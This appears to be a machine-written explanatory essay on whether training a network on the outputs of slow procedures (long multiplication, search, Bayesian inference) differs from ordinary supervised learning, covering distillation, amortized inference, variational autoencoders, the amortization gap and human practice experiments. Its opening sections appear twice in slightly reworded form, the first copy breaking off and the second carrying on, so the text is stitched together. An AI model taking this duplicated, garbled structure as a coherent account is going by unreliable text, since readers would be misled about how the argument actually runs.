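# Is training on the answers of expensive reasoning different from ordinary supervised learning?

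## The question and the terms it needs

Supervised learning is machine learning in which a program works out a rule from examples paired with their answers. Often the answers come from people, who might label photographs, or from measurements, such as a gauge's record of rainfall. In some well-known AI systems, they come from another computation, such as a search through possible moves, a long calculation or several pages of written reasoning. Engineers then train a neural network to give the same answers immediately, without those steps. Whether this differs from ordinary supervised learning in any way that matters is a question for learning theory, and also for epistemology, because it depends on what anyone can learn from a conclusion when they already had the grounds for it.

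The question came up in almost this form around the turn of 2025 on LessWrong, an online discussion forum. Adam Shai, who had left experimental neuroscience for AI safety research a year earlier and wrote about the move in *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*, was looking for a way to think about test-time compute, the computation a system uses to answer a query. The main example was chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Shai started from amortization, which means doing a large computation once, in training, so that many later queries need less. Training directly on questions and answers amortizes because the model learns a "shortcut" from question to answer. Long reasoning at answer time uses more computation on each query instead, which Shai called a kind of "un-amortization".

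Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that one could reason at length about many queries, write down the answers, and train a model on the resulting "(query, well-thought guess)" pairs. A commenter, Shai, could not see how this was "different from other forms of supervised learning". Taylor answered that Shai's description of training on questions and answers "sounds like supervised learning". Shai then asked whether Taylor's procedure counts as amortized inference, compared with training on the query, the reasoning and the guess together. Taylor claimed no great knowledge of amortized inference and had forgotten the concept. *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, which Taylor co-wrote (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013), had described a class of algorithms for it.

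### Supervised learning and three rows of data

*Supervised learning*, an entry in the online mathematics wiki nLab, gives a formal definition that starts with pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) sampled independently from an unknown distribution D. Here x is the query and y is the label. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the output of a rule f is from the label; in the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The aim is to find a rule whose expected loss on new pairs from D is as small as possible. Since D is unknown, the learner instead looks for a rule that makes the average loss over the n examples, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), small.

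What justifies the substitution is a guarantee. In its simplest textbook form the learner chooses among N candidate rules, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every one of the N rules satisfies

expected loss ≤ average training loss + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ at one per cent, the last term is about 0.03, so a rule that fits the training data perfectly is wrong on at most three per cent of new queries. For a large neural network, N is so large that this version of the bound is useless. Sharper bounds replace ln N with finer measures of what the network can fit. All of these bounds require new queries to come from the same distribution as the training queries, and none includes a term for where a label came from.

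Now compare three rows that a training set might contain.

| Query | Intermediate steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a photo | none | "cat" |
| 47 × 86 | none | 4042 |
| 47 × 86 | 282 + 3760 | 4042 |

The photo is the standard case. The other two rows contain a product computed by long multiplication, which is an example of a slow procedure, a method R that takes a lot of computation to turn a query x into an answer R(x). Here R multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 80 to get 3760, and adds the results. R(x) is called a slow answer, and the steps that produce it are called the trace. The teacher is whatever supplies the labels, and the student is the network that learns to reproduce them. Answer-only training uses rows like the middle one, which leave out the trace, while trace training uses rows like the last, which include it.

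A student that gives 4042 at once must compute it in a forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers, which allows only a fixed number of steps one after another. It can't imitate a procedure with more steps than that, so it has to find another route. Shai's word "shortcut" covers two different kinds. A computational shortcut reaches the same answer in fewer serial steps. For example, adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds if all the additions within a round happen at once. A spurious shortcut fits the training queries but fails elsewhere. If every multiplication in the training set happened to have 86 as its second factor, a network could fit the data perfectly by multiplying the first number by 86 and ignoring the second, but it would get 47 × 85 wrong.

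### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another model, or of the same model run with more computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. Averaging many networks gives better predictions than using one, but running them all for millions of users takes too much computation, so they trained a single small network to match the average.

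Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every class, rather than just its answer. Even the probabilities of wrong classes are informative. For example, a classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. To give such small numbers more influence on training, they softened the probabilities. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, its probability is qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and raising the "temperature" T above its usual value of 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The student trains on these soft labels at the same high temperature, then uses T = 1 after training.

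On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In speech recognition, a single network classified 58.9 per cent of audio frames correctly, the average of ten such networks 61.1 per cent, and a single student trained on the ten networks' outputs 60.8 per cent. In another digit experiment, the experimenters removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6 per cent of the test 3s correctly once they had raised one number, its bias towards answering "3". They tuned that number on the test set itself, which inflates the figure somewhat. The soft labels on the other digits had given the student enough information about what makes a stroke look like a 3.

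*Barnamala*, a 2026 paper on recognizing handwritten Devanagari characters, still uses the recipe and explicitly follows Hinton's framework. It takes its soft labels from nine networks, each run on an image and its mirror image, and gives them a weight of 0.7 against 0.3 for the true label.

These results are limited as evidence about slow answers in two ways. First, long multiplication returns only 4042, with no probabilities for near misses, so a student of R usually lacks the extra information that helped so much with the digits. Second, Hinton's teacher uses a lot of compute because it is big. Ten networks can run side by side in the time of one, so the student never has to squeeze a long sequence of steps into a short one, as a student of long multiplication or of a chess search must.

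### The case that nothing is new

The commenter's doubt can be put much more strongly than it was in Shai's thread. Take any slow procedure R that gives one answer per query. If the queries have a distribution, so do the pairs (x, R(x)), and the definition of supervised learning already covers them. This is the special case where the query fully determines the label, which textbooks treat as the easy one. The loss and the algorithm are the same, since gradient descent computes each adjustment of the network from the query, the label and the network's current output, regardless of how the label was produced. The guarantee also holds without a new proof. Soft labels fit too, because the definition in nLab allows a label to be a list of numbers.

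Suppose two laboratories each have a file of a million multiplication problems with their products. At the first, a computer worked out every product by long multiplication. At the second, a clerk guessed every product and happened to be right each time, so the two files are identical. Each laboratory trains the same network from the same starting weights, on the same rows in the same order. The two trained networks have identical weights, so the effort that went into the first file made no difference to what its network learned.

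The literature on amortized inference offers some support for the deflationary view that this training is just ordinary supervised learning. Stuhlmüller and colleagues wrote that their framework can use any supervised technique that supports sampling from its predictions, so standard tools can handle the learning step in their method. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list "learning" and "amortized inference" side by side, as if they were synonyms.

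For a fixed file of queries and answers I see no reply to this argument, and there may not be one.

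## The question and the terms it needs

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples paired with answers. Often the answers come from people, who might label photographs, or from measurements, such as a gauge's record of rainfall. In some well-known AI systems, they come from another computation. A search through possible moves, a long calculation or several pages of written reasoning produces an answer to each of many questions, and engineers then train a neural network to give the same answers without repeating that work. Whether this practice differs from ordinary supervised learning in any way that matters is a question for learning theory, and also for epistemology, because it depends on what anyone can learn from a conclusion whose grounds were already available.

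The question came up in almost this form on the online forum LessWrong around the turn of 2025. Adam Shai, an AI safety researcher, was looking for a way to think about test-time compute, the computation a system does when it answers a query. One example was chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Shai started from amortization, which means doing a large computation once, in training, so that many later queries need little. Training directly on questions and answers amortizes because the model learns a "shortcut" from one to the other. Long reasoning at answer time does the opposite, and Shai called it a type of "un-amortization".

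Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that one could reason at length about many queries, write down the answers, and train a model on the resulting "(query, well-thought guess)" pairs. A commenter, Shai, could not see how this was "different from other forms of supervised learning". Taylor largely accepted this, writing that Shai's description of training on questions and answers "sounds like supervised learning". Shai then asked whether the method counts as amortized inference at all, compared with training on the query, the reasoning and the guess together. Taylor had already disclaimed much knowledge of amortized inference and had forgotten the concept, although *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) had described a class of algorithms for it.

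### Supervised learning and three rows of data

The formal definition in *supervised learning*, an entry in the online mathematics wiki nLab, begins with pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, where x is the query and y is the label. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the output of a rule f is from the label; in the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The aim is to find a rule whose expected loss on new pairs from D is as small as possible. Since D is unknown, the learner instead looks for a rule with a small average loss over the available examples, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

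What justifies the substitution is a guarantee. In its simplest textbook form the learner chooses among N candidate rules, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every one of the N rules satisfies

expected loss ≤ average training loss + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ at one per cent, the last term is about 0.03. So, with 99 per cent confidence, a rule that fits all the training data will be wrong on no more than about three per cent of new queries. For a large neural network, N is so large that this bound is useless, and sharper bounds replace ln N with finer measures of what the network can fit. These bounds still require new queries to come from the same distribution as the training queries, and they still have no term for where the labels came from.

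Now compare three rows that a training set might contain.

| Query | Intermediate steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a photo | none | "cat" |
| 47 × 86 | none | 4042 |
| 47 × 86 | 282 + 3760 | 4042 |

The photo is the standard case. The other two rows hold the result of long multiplication, an example of a slow procedure R that turns a query x into an answer R(x). Here R multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 80 to get 3760, and adds. We call R(x) a slow answer and the steps that lead to it the trace. The teacher is whatever supplies the labels, and the student is the network that learns to reproduce them. Answer-only training uses rows like (47 × 86, 4042) and leaves out the trace, while trace training keeps steps such as 282 + 3760.

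A student that gives 4042 at once must compute it in a forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers, which allows only a fixed number of steps one after another. If the procedure has more steps than that, the student cannot imitate it step by step and must use another method. Shai's word "shortcut" covers two different kinds of method. A computational shortcut gets the same answer in fewer serial steps. For example, adding a thousand numbers one at a time takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds if all the additions within a round happen at once. A spurious shortcut fits the training queries but fails elsewhere. If every multiplication in the training set had 86 as its second factor, a network could fit the data perfectly by multiplying the first number by 86 and ignoring the second, but it would get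 47 × 85 wrong.

### Distillation

Distillation is training a student model on the outputs of another model, or of the same model using more computation. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credits Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. The average of many networks predicts better than one network but takes too much computation to run for large numbers of users, so Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a single network to match the average.

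The student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every class, not just the teacher's answer. The probabilities of wrong classes are informative because they show which mistakes are more likely. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, and a far smaller one of being mistaken for a carrot. Such small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues softened them. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, its probability is qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and raising the "temperature" T above its usual value of 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The student learned from these soft labels at the same high temperature and used T = 1 after training.

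On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A small network made 146 when it learned from the true labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. In speech recognition, a single network classified 58.9 per cent of audio frames correctly, ten such networks averaged together 61.1 per cent, and a single student of the ten 60.8 per cent. In another digit experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. After the experimenters raised the student's bias towards answering "3", it still classified 98.6 per cent of the test 3s correctly, because the soft labels on the other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. The experimenters tuned that bias on the test set itself, so the figure is somewhat inflated.

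Researchers still use this method. *Barnamala* (2026), a paper on recognizing handwritten Devanagari characters, takes its soft labels from nine networks, each run on an image and its mirror image. It gives the soft labels a weight of 0.7 and the true label a weight of 0.3.

These results are limited evidence about training on slow answers. Long multiplication returns a single answer, such as 4042, without a spread of near misses, so a student of R usually lacks the extra information that helped so much with the digits. Hinton's teacher also uses a lot of compute because it is big. Its ten networks can run in parallel in the time of one, so the student does not have to compress a long sequence of steps into a short one, as a student of long multiplication or chess search must.

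### The case that nothing is new

The doubt in Shai's thread can be put much more strongly than the commenter put it. If any slow procedure R gives one answer per query and the queries have a distribution, then the pairs (x, R(x)) have one too, and the definition of supervised learning covers them as they stand. Here x determines y, which is a special case that textbooks treat as the easy one. The loss is the same, and so is the algorithm, since gradient descent computes each adjustment of the network from the query, the label and the network's current output, regardless of how the label was produced. The guarantee also holds without a new proof. Soft labels fit the definition too, because nLab's version allows a label to be a list of numbers.

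In a thought experiment, two laboratories each have a file of a million multiplication problems with their answers. A computer worked out the answers in the first file by long multiplication. A clerk guessed the answers in the second and happened to be right every time, so the files are identical. Each laboratory trains the same network from the same starting weights, on the same rows in the same order. The two networks end up with identical weights, so the arithmetic behind the first file makes no difference to the trained network.

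The literature on amortized inference also offers some support for this deflationary view. Stuhlmüller and colleagues wrote that their framework can use any supervised technique that supports sampling from its predictions, so standard tools can handle the learning step. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list "learning" and "amortized inference" side by side, as if they were the same thing.

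For a fixed file of queries and answers, the argument is correct. It does not settle which files a trainer can obtain, how hard it is for a network to learn the rule behind the labels, or what anyone can do with R after training. A difference in any of these respects counts as a real one if it changes how many examples the student needs or which queries it answers correctly after training.

### Six candidate differences

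1. The label is computable from the query. Anyone who can multiply can get from 47 × 86 to 4042, whereas nobody can calculate from a hospital scan whether the patient was alive five years later. In one sense, then, a slow answer adds nothing to what the query and the procedure had already fixed, and it is puzzling that a student should learn anything from it. The cat photo sits awkwardly in between. An annotator's brain computes "cat" from the picture too, but by a procedure that nobody can write down.

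2. The label carries no noise from the world, only the procedure's own errors. Random mislabelling tends to wash out as examples accumulate. A procedure that always forgets to carry is wrong by rule, and a student can learn that rule as readily as the right one. The guarantee therefore concerns agreement with R and not truth: if the student departs from R on three per cent of queries and R is wrong on two per cent, the student may be wrong on as many as five. Hinton and colleagues found that mixing in some true labels helped, which is an option only where somebody has them.

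3. A trainer can have a label for any query, on request. The transfer set in distillation, meaning the queries that the teacher labels for the student, can consist entirely of unlabeled data. If the student does badly on products with a zero in the middle, the trainer can order ten thousand more of them, while a hospital has to wait five years for its outcomes. The same-distribution condition loses some of its sting when the trainer picks the distribution. Each label still costs a full run of R, though, and a patient annotator also takes requests, so this looks like a difference of degree.

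4. The trainer can show the trace. A participant in the LessWrong exchange compared learning without it to working out the rules of chess from every tenth move of a game: possible with enough computing power, perhaps, but in some sense exponentially harder than watching every move. The deflationary reply is that a trace is just a longer label. That is true of the algorithm, but the file is no longer the same file, and the thought experiment with the lucky clerk does not apply.

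5. The procedure is still there at answer time. Someone who doubts the student's 4042 can multiply 47 by 86 again, and can do so only for the queries where a mistake would be costly. This is the option that Shai had in mind with "un-amortization". A network that predicts survival from scans has no such fallback. It also raises the question of how much of the work the student needs to take over in the first place.

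6. The student can go inside the procedure and help to produce better labels. Suppose it has learned all products of two-digit numbers. Then 4786 × 5312 splits into four products that it can supply (47 × 53, 47 × 12, 86 × 53 and 86 × 12), long multiplication shifts and adds them, and the results become training labels for four-digit numbers. Taylor pointed to two schemes with this kind of loop, the game-playing program AlphaZero and Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification. Nothing like it happens with the photos, where a better cat classifier does not make the annotators any better. But a wrong value for 47 × 53 now goes into the label of every larger product that contains it, and the next student learns from those.

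## Amortized inference in statistics and in people

Shai's last question to Taylor was whether training on well-thought guesses counts as amortized inference. The term has a fairly definite meaning in statistics, where the slow procedure is usually Bayesian inference, a way of calculating how probable each hypothesis is given some data. Psychologists have used the idea to study whether people save effort by reusing earlier reasoning. Their experiments also bear on whether someone who repeats a slow procedure gets faster at it or just remembers its answers.

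### Bayesian inference as a slow procedure

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h once someone has observed data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here P(h) is the probability of h before seeing the data (the prior), P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(h | d) is the posterior. The numerator is usually easy to compute, but the denominator is a sum over every possible hypothesis h′. In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2019) considers someone who sees part of a scene and has to guess what else is in it. If there are 26 unseen objects and each could be any of 1,000 kinds, there are 1,000²⁶, or 10⁷⁸, hypotheses, on the scale of the number of atoms in the universe.

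Statisticians often avoid computing the sum by sampling. In Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a program holds one hypothesis at a time and considers a small random change to it. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change to a more probable hypothesis, and it accepts a change to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's probability divided by the old one's. The sum is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the ratio. Over a long run, the share of steps spent on each hypothesis approaches its posterior probability. But the program has to take the steps one after another, and it may need many thousands of them. In the terms introduced earlier, d is the query, the posterior is the slow answer, and the sequence of hypotheses visited is the trace.

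Such a program starts from nothing each time, so answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call this property memorylessness. People do not seem to work like that. In Gershman and Goodman's example, most viewers struggle at first to find anything in a blotchy picture of a Dalmatian, but once they have made out the dog, they see it immediately every time. Exact repeats are rare, however, and Gershman and Goodman use "amortized inference" for the harder problem of reusing past inferences to answer new, related queries.

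### When amortization pays

Let C_train be the total cost of producing the fast answerer, and let c_slow and c_fast be the costs of one slow and one fast answer. Answering N queries slowly costs N × c_slow, and answering them fast costs C_train + N × c_fast. The fast way is cheaper when

N > C_train / (c_slow − c_fast).

Suppose that training takes 100,000 seconds of computing, a slow answer takes 10 seconds and a fast one takes 0.01 seconds. Training then starts to save computing time overall after about 10,000 queries (100,000 / 9.99). For a million queries, the slow procedure would run for almost 116 days, while the student would need a little over a day of training and less than three hours to answer.

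When the training labels are slow answers, the time spent producing them counts toward C_train. In the example, 100,000 seconds is enough to produce at most 10,000 labels, with no time left for the training itself. A trainer who produces n labels therefore needs at least n further queries to recover the time spent, unless somebody needed those n answers anyway. Stuhlmüller and colleagues assume this case and ask how to use the results left over from earlier inference tasks.

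The rule also assumes that a fast answer is as good as a slow one. If a fifth of the queries still need the slow procedure, the average saving falls to 7.99 seconds per query and the break-even point rises to about 12,500 queries.

This accounting doesn't apply to a network that predicts five-year survival from a scan, because there is no slow procedure to compare it with. It does apply to the cat photos, where c_slow is the annotator's wage. A trainer can therefore use it to decide whether a student is worth having, but not to distinguish slow answers from ordinary labels or to determine what the student learns.

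### Three ways to train a fast answerer

Suppose someone wants a network that splits a number into its two prime factors, so that 4183 gives 47 and 89. One way is to run a factoring program on many numbers and train on its answers. Another way, which takes less compute, is to pick the primes first, multiply them, and store the product as the query and the primes as the label. A third way uses no labels. The network proposes two factors, and training penalizes it according to how far their product is from the original number. All three ways amortize factoring, but only the first trains on slow answers. Statisticians use the same three ways for Bayesian inference.

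The backwards method is one of two that Stuhlmüller and colleagues describe. Their models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A stochastic inverse is a conditional probability in the opposite direction, such as the probability of a cause given its effect. The smallest case has two variables, an illness and a test result. Suppose 1 per cent of people have the illness, and the test is positive for 90 per cent of the ill and 9 per cent of the healthy. A program simulates 100,000 patients by following the arrow, randomly choosing whether each is ill and then drawing a test result. On average, 900 ill patients and 8,910 healthy ones test positive. The program finds the inverse by counting the fraction of positives who are ill, which is 900 / 9,810, or about 9 per cent.

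With two variables, Bayes' rule gives the same figure in one line, so the method is worth using only in larger networks, where it chains many inverses together from the observations back to their causes. Even in this small case, though, the slow answer, 9 per cent, appears nowhere in the training data, because each imaginary patient with a positive test is labelled either "ill" or "healthy". A student that learns the frequencies of these labels still gives 9 per cent. Stuhlmüller and colleagues proved that the counts converge on the right conditional probabilities as the number of samples grows.

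Convergence can be slow when the interesting cases are rare. If one person in a million has the illness, 100,000 imaginary patients will probably include no ill ones. The alternative is to run the slow procedure on actual observations and train on the posterior samples it produces. Stuhlmüller and colleagues showed that this also works, and that samples gathered for one set of observations help with others, because each inverse involves only a few variables and holds regardless of what was observed. In one test, they used a network of 120 variables with 15 observed, trained on samples from ten inference tasks, and measured performance on a different task. More training samples made the new inference converge faster. With the total number of samples fixed, using five tasks or fifteen made little difference. A list of answers to the old tasks would have been useless for the new one, so pieces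 of the procedure must have carried over.

The standard sampler gets stuck when some variables almost determine others, so it cannot produce decent training data. In the same experiments, Stuhlmüller and colleagues therefore loosened the dependencies, trained on the easier problem, and used the trained sampler to generate data for a slightly stricter version, through six stages. Each trained sampler thus helped to make the next one's training data, in work that Taylor co-wrote more than ten years before the LessWrong exchange. The researchers also kept the slow procedure at answer time. The learned inverses only proposed changes within an MCMC run, whose acceptance test rejected bad proposals. With little training, proposals to change up to 20 variables at once did worse than the standard method of changing one at a time, because the test rejected so many of them.

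The method without labels is the one that variational autoencoders use. A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The decoder turns a short list of numbers z, the code, into a picture x, and the encoder goes the other way, from a picture to a guess about its code. The exact answer would be the posterior p(z | x), which takes too long to compute. The encoder instead outputs a simpler distribution q(z | x), often a separate bell curve for each number in the code. Training tries to raise the quantity

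L[q] = average of log p(x, z) − log q(z | x), over codes z drawn from q,

and the two networks between them supply everything in this formula. The reason it works is the identity

log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. For a fixed decoder, log p(x) does not depend on the encoder, so any rise in L[q] lowers the KL divergence between the encoder's answer and the exact posterior by the same amount. The encoder can therefore be trained without computing the exact posterior for any picture.

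So training on Taylor's pairs of queries and well-thought guesses counts as amortized inference, and it still would if the pairs included the reasoning. The term refers to when the computation happens, so it applies whether the training data contain slow answers, backwards samples or no labels at all.

### The amortization gap

An encoder has to serve every picture with the same weights. Its answer for a particular picture may therefore be worse than the answer a separate search on that picture would have found. Let q\* be the best distribution of the permitted kind for a picture x, such as the best set of bell curves. Adding and subtracting L[q\*] splits the encoder's total shortfall in two:

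log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which exists because even the best set of bell curves may not match the true posterior. The second is the amortization gap, which results from using one network instead of a fresh search. Neither can be negative, since L never exceeds log p(x) and q\* is by definition the best of the permitted distributions. In the multiplication example, the approximation gap corresponds to the teacher's errors in long multiplication, and the amortization gap to the student's departures from the teacher.

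Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured both in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). They trained autoencoders on three sets of pictures, then searched for q\* separately for each of 1,000 digits, 1,000 items of clothing and 100 colour photographs. Each search adjusted the bell curves until ten successive blocks of 100 steps brought no improvement. It therefore took at least 1,000 steps, while the encoder takes one forward pass. The gaps below are for bell-curve encoders and are given in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

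| Pictures | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Colour photographs, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the hardest pictures, most of the shortfall came from amortization. The encoder had trained on all the pictures in the table but still did not give each one its best answer. A larger encoder, with 500 units in each hidden layer instead of 200, reduced the amortization gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. When Cremer and colleagues kept a decoder for digits fixed and retrained an encoder with no hidden layers, the gap was 43.22 nats.

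A bigger encoder does not fully solve the problem. Cremer and colleagues also measured the gaps on clothing pictures that they had kept out of training. The approximation gap was about the same for new pictures as for old ones, which means that the separate search worked equally well on both. The encoder did worse on the new pictures, and the larger encoder overfitted so much that it did worse than a smaller one with a more flexible family of distributions. The slow search, unlike the encoder that learns to replace it, works as well on new queries because it was never trained on any.

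*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity harms generalization, and that restricting it can keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes using the encoder for a first guess and then improving that guess with a short search on each query, so that the student takes over only part of the work.

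The relative size of the two gaps probably does not carry over to other slow procedures. A decoder trains alongside its encoder, and Cremer and colleagues found that it learns to produce posteriors that suit the permitted distributions, which shrinks the approximation gap. A fixed procedure such as long multiplication does not adapt to the student in this way. The encoders were also not trained on slow answers, so the measurements show how much accuracy is lost by answering every query with one network, however it was trained. The method does carry over, because anyone who still has the slow procedure can run it on a new query and compare the result with the student's answer.

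### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge extended the idea from inference to optimization in general in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer searches for the best response to each new situation, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a dataset of situations and successful solutions, then applies it. A commenter on the post defined the two more neatly than the post's equations do. Given a query x, the direct system outputs the answer y with the lowest loss, while the amortized system outputs f(x), where f has been trained to have a low average loss on the dataset. Training a network on ChessBench, a dataset of a chess engine's evaluations, is amortized planning in this sense.

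Part of Millidge's account supports the view that training on the answers of a reasoning procedure is ordinary supervised learning. Amortization turns an optimization problem into a supervised learning problem, and essentially all supervised learning is amortized, with human class labels used in place of ideal solutions. The interesting contrast is then between a student model and the procedure it replaces, rather than between two kinds of training.

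Millidge expected direct and amortized optimizers to differ in what they gain from more computing and in how much data they need. Extra computing at answer time lets a direct optimizer search deeper, so its behaviour can end up far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer can go only as far from its data as its network generalizes, so more computing mostly brings it closer to the distribution of solutions in its dataset. A chess search can play well from the rules alone if it has enough computing power, but a purely amortized player would need to see millions of games.

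Commenters objected that Millidge divided systems too sharply into two types. One saw a spectrum, with systems doing more or less optimizing of their own. Another doubted that a direct optimizer needs loops and explicit search, since the space of feed-forward networks is large and nobody knows what it contains. The same commenter added that language models imitate purposeful people rather well, which suggests something close to search inside a forward pass. The reply was that a network could have learned rules of thumb that look purposeful but involve no search. Millidge had conceded in a postscript that training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network, although a powerful one would be hard to build in a pass of fixed length with no branching.

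Another objection to the claim about unlimited computing is that a trainer could spend the extra computing on producing more data, until the dataset contained whatever a direct search could have found. This seems right for answers that the slow procedure can already reach. It makes the distinction depend on how the trainer uses the computing, and it greatly weakens the comparison between a search and a student with fixed data.

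One comment pointed to a case in which people have compared direct and amortized methods on the same target, the score from a reward model, which is a network that scores a language model's outputs. The direct method generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, while the amortized method trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs at the first attempt. According to the commenter, research on what happens when a system over-optimizes an imperfect score has found curves of a different mathematical form for the two methods, which is some evidence for a real difference in behaviour. But the amortized method there was reinforcement learning. The commenter suggested a test closer to training on slow answers, which was to select outputs by score and then train on them with ordinary supervised learning.

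If the distinction is one of degree, an amortized system could have learned anything from a table of remembered answers to a compressed version of the procedure that works on any query. Stuhlmüller and colleagues compared both kinds of learner in a small experiment with 12 variables, using a table of counts and logistic regression, which fits a formula to the data. The formula did better with few training samples because it generalized, but the table overtook it as samples accumulated because the formula could not represent the true answer exactly. Which kind is better therefore depends on how many examples there are for each distinct query.

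### Practice on the alphabet

A simple test can show whether people who get faster with practice have become better at a procedure or have stored its answers. They practise a slow procedure on some items until they are fast, then try items they have not practised. They should stay fast on the new items if they have become better at the procedure, and slow down again if they have stored the answers.

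Logan and Klapp (1991), in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, ran this test with sums such as A + 2 = C, which participants had to judge true or false. Beginners count through the alphabet, so A + 5 takes them longer than A + 2. The extra time per step is a sign that they are still counting. With practice, that extra time shrank until the size of the number hardly mattered. It came back when participants were given letters they had not practised.

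The result fits the theory Logan had proposed in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988). In this theory, people store an episode every time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, they try to remember the answer while also calculating it, and they use whichever answer comes first. As stored episodes accumulate, memory more often provides the answer first, so calculation itself need not get any faster.

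Logan and Klapp also had people learn a small set of the sums by rote, and the time people took to answer soon stopped depending on the number added. Rote learning is a human version of answer-only training, and for the sums in the set it had the same effect as long practice at counting.

These experiments don't show that a network trained on answers must memorize them too. They used few enough sums to remember, and people know the alphabet as a sequence, with no obvious quicker way to jump five letters. A network trained on a million multiplication problems has more to store and more regularities to exploit. The experiments do show that a learner can reach perfect speed and accuracy on practised queries while learning nothing about the rest. A good test therefore includes unpractised queries, because people slowed down again on new letters, and no measurement on the old letters would have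 revealed that they had memorized the answers rather than learned a faster method.

### Reusing part of an earlier answer

A remembered answer can still help with a new query that contains the old one, as 4786 × 5312 contains 47 × 53. Gershman and Goodman looked for this effect in 146 people recruited online. Participants saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defected with probability 0.5, and every other officer with probability 0.7 if the immediate superior defected and 0.3 if the superior stayed loyal. The small query was about a middle-ranking officer, given what two subordinates had done. The larger one was about the general, given what the same two subordinates and another middle-ranking officer had done.

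The answer to a small query can be reused in a larger one. If both subordinates defect, the probability that their superior has defected is 0.845. The probability that the general has defected is then 0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 0.155, or about 0.64, and it rises to 0.80 if the other middle-ranking officer has defected too. Someone who put the first probability at 0.6 and reused it would arrive at 0.73 rather than 0.80. So if people reuse their answers, each person's mistakes on the small query should show up in their answer to the larger one.

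Gershman and Goodman gave half of the participants the small query first. In this group, predictions calculated from each person's answer to it correlated with their later answer to the larger query (r = 0.28). The group that received the larger query first showed no significant correlation (r = −0.11). Neither group showed a significant correlation for a control query that had the same structure but did not contain the small query. In a further experiment with 103 people, answers to the larger query were relatively faster when the small query came first.

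The effects are modest. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in answers, and the main comparisons between the groups only just reach the usual threshold of significance. The speed result is also harder to interpret because the paper labels its target query inconsistently. On one reading, the target came after the comparison query in one group and before it in the other, so general practice could explain some of the gain.

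*Remembrance of Inferences Past* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) reported larger effects in a series of experiments. Participants were told about one object in a photograph, such as a table, and estimated the probability that the photograph also contained an object beginning with C. Some versions of the question listed typical examples (chair, computer, curtain), some listed odd ones (cannon, cow, canoe), and some listed none. The examples make no logical difference, since the question always covers every object beginning with C. The next question never listed examples and was slightly broader, such as the probability of an object beginning with C or R.

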